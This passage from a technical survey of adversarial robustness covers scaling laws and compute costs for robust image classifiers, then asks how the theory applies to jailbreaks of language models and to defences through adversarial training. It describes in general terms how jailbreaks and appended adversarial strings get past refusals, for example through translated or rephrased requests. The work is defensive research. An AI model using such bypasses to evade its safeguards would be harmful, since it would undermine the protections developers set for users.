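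The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number, and the benefit of adding more images diminishes much sooner when they are poor. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. With a poor generator (an FID of 35.5), the best use of ten times more computation was to make the network about 5.4 times larger and the training set only 1.9 times larger. With a good generator (an FID of 1.8), the best use was to make both roughly three times larger.

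### The cost of an adversarial update

Every attack step during training needs a forward pass through the network, to compute the loss, and a backward pass, to compute its gradient with respect to the image. An attack of k steps therefore adds k forward and backward passes to every update. Bartoldson and colleagues count the cost in units of one forward pass:

- An ordinary update costs 3 units: 1 for the forward pass and 2 for the backward pass, which has to compute gradients for the weights as well.
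- An attack step costs 2 units, because its backward pass skips the weights. Ten steps cost 20, and one further pass on the unaltered image brings the attack to 21.
- The TRADES loss compares the network's outputs on the altered and unaltered images. Two forward passes and a backward pass through both cost another 6.

The total is 27 units, nine times the computation of an ordinary update. With k attack steps the ratio is (2k + 7)/3, so a one-step attack would reduce it to three.

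One-step training is unreliable, however. The network may suddenly lose its robustness to stronger attacks while still withstanding the weak attack used in training. This is called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that failed this way in about half of its runs, and a safeguard that prevented the failure in all four runs tested. With the safeguard, a small network (ResNet-18) reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget, 0.5 points above the strongest earlier fast method. In the paper's comparison, only a multi-step method that used several times as much compute did better.

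The best run of Bartoldson and colleagues took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By their accounting, ordinary training of a network with 53 million parameters for 200 passes over CIFAR-10 would take about 5 × 10¹⁷, so the robust run used over 2,000 times as much computation. The attack steps account for only a factor of nine. The rest comes from the larger network and the much larger number of images.

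### A scaling law and its ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas for the loss under attack. For images of perfect quality, one of them is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. E remains however large both become. Training takes about 7,822·N·D operations, compared with about 6·N·D for a language model. The multiplier is so large partly because of the attack and partly because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image.

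The formula implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%.

Bartoldson and colleagues' fitted value for the irreducible loss, E, is 0.48. They predict a loss of 0.53 at 10²⁵ operations, so nearly all of the remaining loss would by then be irreducible. The irreducible loss corresponds to a maximum accuracy of about 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

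Both 90% figures are uncertain. The forecast extends the curve to about a billion times the computation of the largest run, and it assumes the same family of networks and the same training method. E is the loss that this method cannot remove, and a different method could have a lower E. The human figure comes from three members of the research team, who looked only at the 2,629 test images on which the best network failed under attack. It assumes that they would have classified all the others correctly.

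Little has happened since to test the forecast. The top RobustBench score, 75.3%, is only 1.6 points above the 2024 result of Bartoldson and colleagues. It comes from a network with the same architecture, to which Amini and colleagues applied a modification called MeanSparse after training.

### Which explanation fits the curves

**Label changes.** Bartoldson and colleagues judged that the altered image no longer showed its labelled class in 727 of the network's 2,629 failures. In 39% of these cases, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate from 90.5% to 96.5%. Label changes thus explain about 28% of the network's errors, but the network is still 17 points behind people when they are excluded. They are even less likely to explain the certified results, which allow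 much smaller changes to the image. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74. Prach and Lampert's budget was about one-twelfth of that, and their best network still left 38% of test images uncertified.

**Too little capacity.** Some networks have more than enough capacity to fit 50,000 training images robustly, and the 79-million-parameter network did better than one more than three times its size. But capacity matters more as the data grow. Under the scaling law, the network and the training set should grow together, and Prach and Lampert found diminishing returns when they enlarged only the training set. A network that fits the training images may also be too small to represent a robust classifier of all images, which can require a far larger network according to the theory of Li and colleagues.

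**Too little data or poor algorithms.** The large gap between training and test images, the steady gain per doubling and the success of generated images all favour a shortage of data. Generated images complicate this explanation, though. EDM, one of the generators that Bartoldson and colleagues used, learned from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Its output cannot contain more information about the world than those images and the generator's own design supply. If a classifier becomes more robust by training on that output, the original images must have contained useful information that direct adversarial training failed to extract. (This does not apply to every result with generated images. The 78.1% network relied on a filter trained on 940 million other images.)

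Too little data and poor algorithms are therefore hard to separate as causes of low robust accuracy. Whether a training set is too small depends on the learner's assumptions, and the thresholding layer on MNIST and the generators on CIFAR-10 both work by adding better ones. Finding such assumptions has been slow. Prach and Lampert cite a large comparison of certified methods in which designs with very different memory and computing needs reached similar robust accuracy. They see this as a sign that the barrier is deeper than engineering. The measurements are compatible with that view, but they cannot show that 50,000 images are too few for every learner.

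### Whether voting would help

The distribution-free theorems rely on majority votes, and Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether a vote of adversarially trained networks would likewise generalize better or reduce robust overfitting. There appears to be no published test of this as of December 2026. Xiong and colleagues report that combining several models has increased robustness in some studies, but this is not evidence for the procedure in the theorems.

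The gain may not be large. In binomial bagging, each network trains on a random half of the images. If the rule of five points per doubling applies, each network scores about five points lower than one trained on all of them. Voting can make up for this only if the networks fail on different altered images, but adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. In the Gaussian model with few examples, one shift defeats every classifier the learner could build, so voting would not help. Hanneke and Shaeiri also mention a proof that, for random-feature models, an ensemble is equivalent to a single wider model, so voting might help no more than using a wider network.

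The experiment would train twenty networks, each on half of CIFAR-10 for the usual number of passes, and would take only about as much computation as ten ordinary adversarial training runs. A fair test would attack the networks' combined vote directly and compare its robustness with that of a single network trained with the same total computation.

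## Whether the results carry over to language models

The best-known attacks on language models are jailbreaks, prompts that make a model produce text its developer trained it not to produce. Defining robust error requires a perturbation set U(x) and a correct label y, and researchers have not agreed on what either should be for jailbreaks.

### What changes when inputs and outputs are text

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why nobody has found a natural limit on what an attacker may do to a language model. An attacker may make only small changes to an image, because replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack. A language model should not produce harmful text whatever the prompt, so the attacker may write anything. That requirement alone is trivial to meet, because a model that refuses every request satisfies it without any data. But the model must also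 answer harmless requests, and no simple distance separates those from harmful ones. It is also unclear what counts as an attack. Rando and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks the model to repeat harmful text already in the prompt.

The correct label for a reply is also a matter of judgement. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that people disagree about what is harmful and that some replies comply with a request but get the content wrong. Researchers usually have another language model judge the replies, and the paper cites evidence that such judges are often only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

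Replies to the same prompt also vary from one attempt to the next. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports scores for ten replies to each prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. If a prompt produces a harmful reply 10% of the time, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one. Robust error therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, which the definition for classifiers does not specify.

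Discrete inputs are less of a problem for the theory. The distribution-free theorems allow any perturbation sets, including sets of strings. Suppose an attacker can add ten tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. Each input then has about 10⁴⁷ altered versions. The base-2 logarithm of this number limits the extra data RERM needs. It is about 156 here, compared with about 12,600 for CIFAR-10 images.

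The worst-case input is harder to find for text than for images, because a gradient shows how to adjust a pixel slightly, whereas tokens are discrete. Schwinn and colleagues wrote in 2025 that automated attacks succeeded considerably less than 100% of the time even against undefended models, and that human attackers did better. In both training and testing, attacks therefore approximate the worst case less reliably for language models than for image classifiers.

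### Learning from an attacker when the perturbation set is unknown

The closest theory comes from Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*. They assume that a perturbation set exists but that the learner has no description of it. The learner can instead query a perfect attack oracle, which takes a classifier and a labelled example and either confirms that the classifier is robust there or returns an altered input that it mislabels. In the realizable setting, a simple algorithm works as follows:

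1. Start with the initial classifier of an online learner.
2. Go through the training examples and query the oracle about each one.
3. Whenever the oracle returns an altered input, give it to the online learner with the original label and continue with the updated classifier.
4. Stop after a complete pass in which every attack fails.

Every successful attack is a mistake by the online learner, so the number of updates is at most the learner's mistake limit. For the best online learner, this limit is the Littlestone dimension of the class, the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force when some classifier in the class labels every example correctly.

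The VC dimension of thresholds on a line stays at 1 as the number of possible thresholds grows, while the Littlestone dimension grows as log₂ of that number. With a million possible thresholds, an adversary can force about 20 mistakes by repeatedly presenting the point that splits the remaining candidates in half and declaring each answer wrong. If the threshold can be any real number, the adversary can keep halving forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

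Montasser and colleagues prove that a learner that has a perfect attack oracle but doesn't know the perturbation set can robustly learn a class, for every perturbation set, exactly when the class's Littlestone dimension is finite. If the learner knows the perturbation set, a finite VC dimension is enough. Thresholds on the real line have a finite VC dimension but an infinite Littlestone dimension, so they can be unlearnable when the perturbation set is unknown. Rounding them to 32 bits reduces their Littlestone dimension to 32.

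In the proof of the lower bound, the true perturbation set is one of many candidates, with one candidate for each threshold in the class. Even a learner who knows the distribution of unaltered inputs must find out which one is correct. With T thresholds, this takes at least ½ · log₂(T − 1) queries, or about ten for a million thresholds. More training examples do not help, because they contain no information about the attacker.

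The algorithm above needs a number of examples proportional to the Littlestone dimension, written lit below. A more elaborate one needs only order d·d*²/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension and d* the dual VC dimension. But its number of oracle queries was of order

2^(d²·d*²) · lit

ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. For d = d* = 11, the first factor is about 10^4,400. Montasser reduced it in 2026 to a polynomial in d and d*, because bagging needs far fewer runs of the simple algorithm, which does the work of RERM here. The factor lit remains.

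A perfect oracle for a language model would have to certify that no permitted prompt succeeds as an attack, which no current attack can do. With an imperfect attacker, the learner can keep a classifier that has survived a long enough series of attacks. On the order of lit · log(lit)/ε examples and queries are enough, but the guarantee covers only that attacker, and a stronger one may still succeed.

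Montasser and colleagues also consider a learner that keeps updating after release, much as a company patches a model after each new jailbreak. If every successful attack is discovered along with its correct label, and some member of the class is perfectly robust, the total number of successful attacks is at most lit, whatever methods the attackers use. This limit is too high to be useful for a large network. A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each can represent at most 2^(128 billion) functions, so the general bound on lit allows up to 128 billion successful attacks.

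*Robust Online Learning* (2026) covers the case in which the learner has a finite list of possible perturbation sets. Its mistake bounds grow only logarithmically with the length of the list. The paper leaves open the online case in which the perturbation set is completely unknown and the learner has only an oracle.

### Model size and adversarial training

The most extensive measurements use language models as classifiers, which avoids the problem of defining harm. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion), on up to six tasks with 20,000 training examples each. The tasks included recognising spam, judging film reviews and checking whether two passwords match. The attacker added a short string of tokens, usually at the end of the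 text. Attack success was the share of initially correct classifications that became wrong after the attack.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

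Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples, added the results to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. Five rounds, which used 1,000 attacked examples in total, cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas robust training of image networks typically lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

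Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given robustness but more computation, because each round costs more. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the Pythia data and found that the computation needed to bring attack success under 10% grows with the number of parameters N as

N^0.60, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78

A model ten times as large needs about four times as much computation for its defence. Pretraining computation for these models grows in proportion to model size, so the defence computation falls by about 60% relative to pretraining. The training recipe varied with model size, which makes the scaling exponent for the defence less certain, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

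Howe and colleagues gave every model the same 20,000 original examples before adversarial training began, so these experiments do not measure sample complexity. Testing whether robustness requires more distinct emails than accuracy does would mean varying that number, as Schmidt and colleagues did with images.

The target also moves with the attacker's computing power. If p is the attack success rate and κ the computation spent on the attack, Howe and colleagues describe the trend as

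p / (1 − p) = c · κᵃ

where c and a depend on the model and the attack. With a = 0.5, for instance, an attacker who succeeds 1% of the time would succeed about 9% of the time with 100 times as much computation. For every model size they compared, attack success rose when attacker and defender both doubled their computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so the defender might eventually come out ahead if the trend continues.

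That comparison assumes that the defender trained against the right kind of attack. Howe and colleagues also took Pythia models trained against strings at the end of an email and tested them on other attacks:

| Attack at test time | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker search, string still at the end | Robustness carries over | Robustness carries over |
| String inserted 90% of the way through | Slow improvement or a plateau | Most robustness carries over |
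| String at the beginning | No reliable transfer | No reliable transfer |

Moving the adversarial string changes the perturbation set, and training against one set did not guarantee robustness to another. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), increasing the size of chat models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters protected them against attacks that required a lot of computation but hardly against those that required little.

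### How much data and computation the defences need

Models that generate text can fail on even simpler changes. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) note that adversarially trained models may refuse a request but comply when someone translates or rephrases it. They attribute these failures to training sets that cover too little of natural language and to the high sample complexity that Schmidt and colleagues proved for Gaussian data. Only the second explanation would be specific to robustness. A rephrased request is an ordinary input, and a model can fail on it without any worst-case search.

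Their remedy resembles the use of generated images. For each harmful reply in a small dataset, a second language model proposes 1,000 prompts, and they keep the 16 most effective, 1,600 in total. They then train the target model on these prompts while an attack perturbs its internal representation of the tokens. The resulting models were substantially more robust to several kinds of attack than models from earlier methods.

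Hu and colleagues also prove that the robust loss on generated prompts differs from the loss on real ones by at most

2Mε

where M is the largest possible loss and ε is the average total variation distance between generated and real prompts for the same reply. (This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts.) With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the losses differ by at most 0.2. Nobody knows the true distribution of prompts, however, so ε is not directly measurable. The generator also learned from a large body of other text, so the 1,600 prompts are not the total amount of data behind the result.

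Other studies disagree about how quickly extra data stops helping. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) trained four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to prefer safe replies and tested them on topics and attack styles absent from training. The models became safer with more examples, and training on the full set reduced attack success by 10% to 30%. By contrast, *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that 25% to 50% of the available attack examples usually worked about as well as all of them. The two studies used different models, methods and tests, so they do not establish how much data language models need in general.

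Making a language model robust to long attacks may take less computation than it seems, because the attacks used in training can be shorter. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) proves that, for simplified transformers, training on added strings of length about √M is enough to defend against strings of length M. If the attacker's strings are four times as long, the training strings only need to be twice as long. Experiments on real language models showed the same trend. Attacks also vary in ways other than length, though, and the result does not cover strings moved to the start of the text.

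Some of the computation needed depends on the training method. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) cut the computation per training step for language-model classifiers by 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness, by adjusting only 0.0118% of the parameters and computing attacks on a smaller extract of the model. Such results lower the amount of computation known to be enough for a defence, but no training experiment can prove that a method needing even less is impossible.

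Showing that the results carry over to language models would require a lower bound on the data or computation needed to learn a realistic language task robustly, and none is known. The nearest result is in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), which uses cryptographic assumptions to prove that filters cannot efficiently detect certain specially constructed prompts, but it concerns filtering rather than learning.

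Language models can fail on tasks that have simple robust solutions, as models did on the concentric spheres. Howe and colleagues used one task in which the model compares two passwords and another in which it compares the lengths of two words. In both, the model has to ignore everything after them. A few lines of code that read only the two passwords or words would be perfectly robust to text added at the end. Attacks still succeeded against the fine-tuned models, and on the word-length task larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.
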